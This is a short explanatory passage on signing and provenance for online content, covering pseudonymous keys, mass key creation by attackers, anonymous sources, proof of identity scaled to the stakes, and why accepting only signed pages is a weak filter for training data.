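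A writer can sign work without revealing a legal name, though, by using one pseudonymous key for everything. Readers can then see that the same keyholder signed each piece. But an attacker can create thousands of keys, so a new key deserves little trust, which again puts new writers at a disadvantage. Alternatively, a newspaper can sign an article and keep its source's name secret. This protects the source but leaves the newspaper to decide whose information gets published.

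Developers can also ask for stronger proof of identity when a mistake would do more harm. A company should know exactly who is asking to change a supplier's bank account, but a search assistant can quote an anonymous post about a local event if it labels the post as unverified and looks for other evidence. For crawled training data, the guidance calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". A developer who accepted only signed pages would exclude many honest anonymous pages and still train on any false claims that known publishers had signed.
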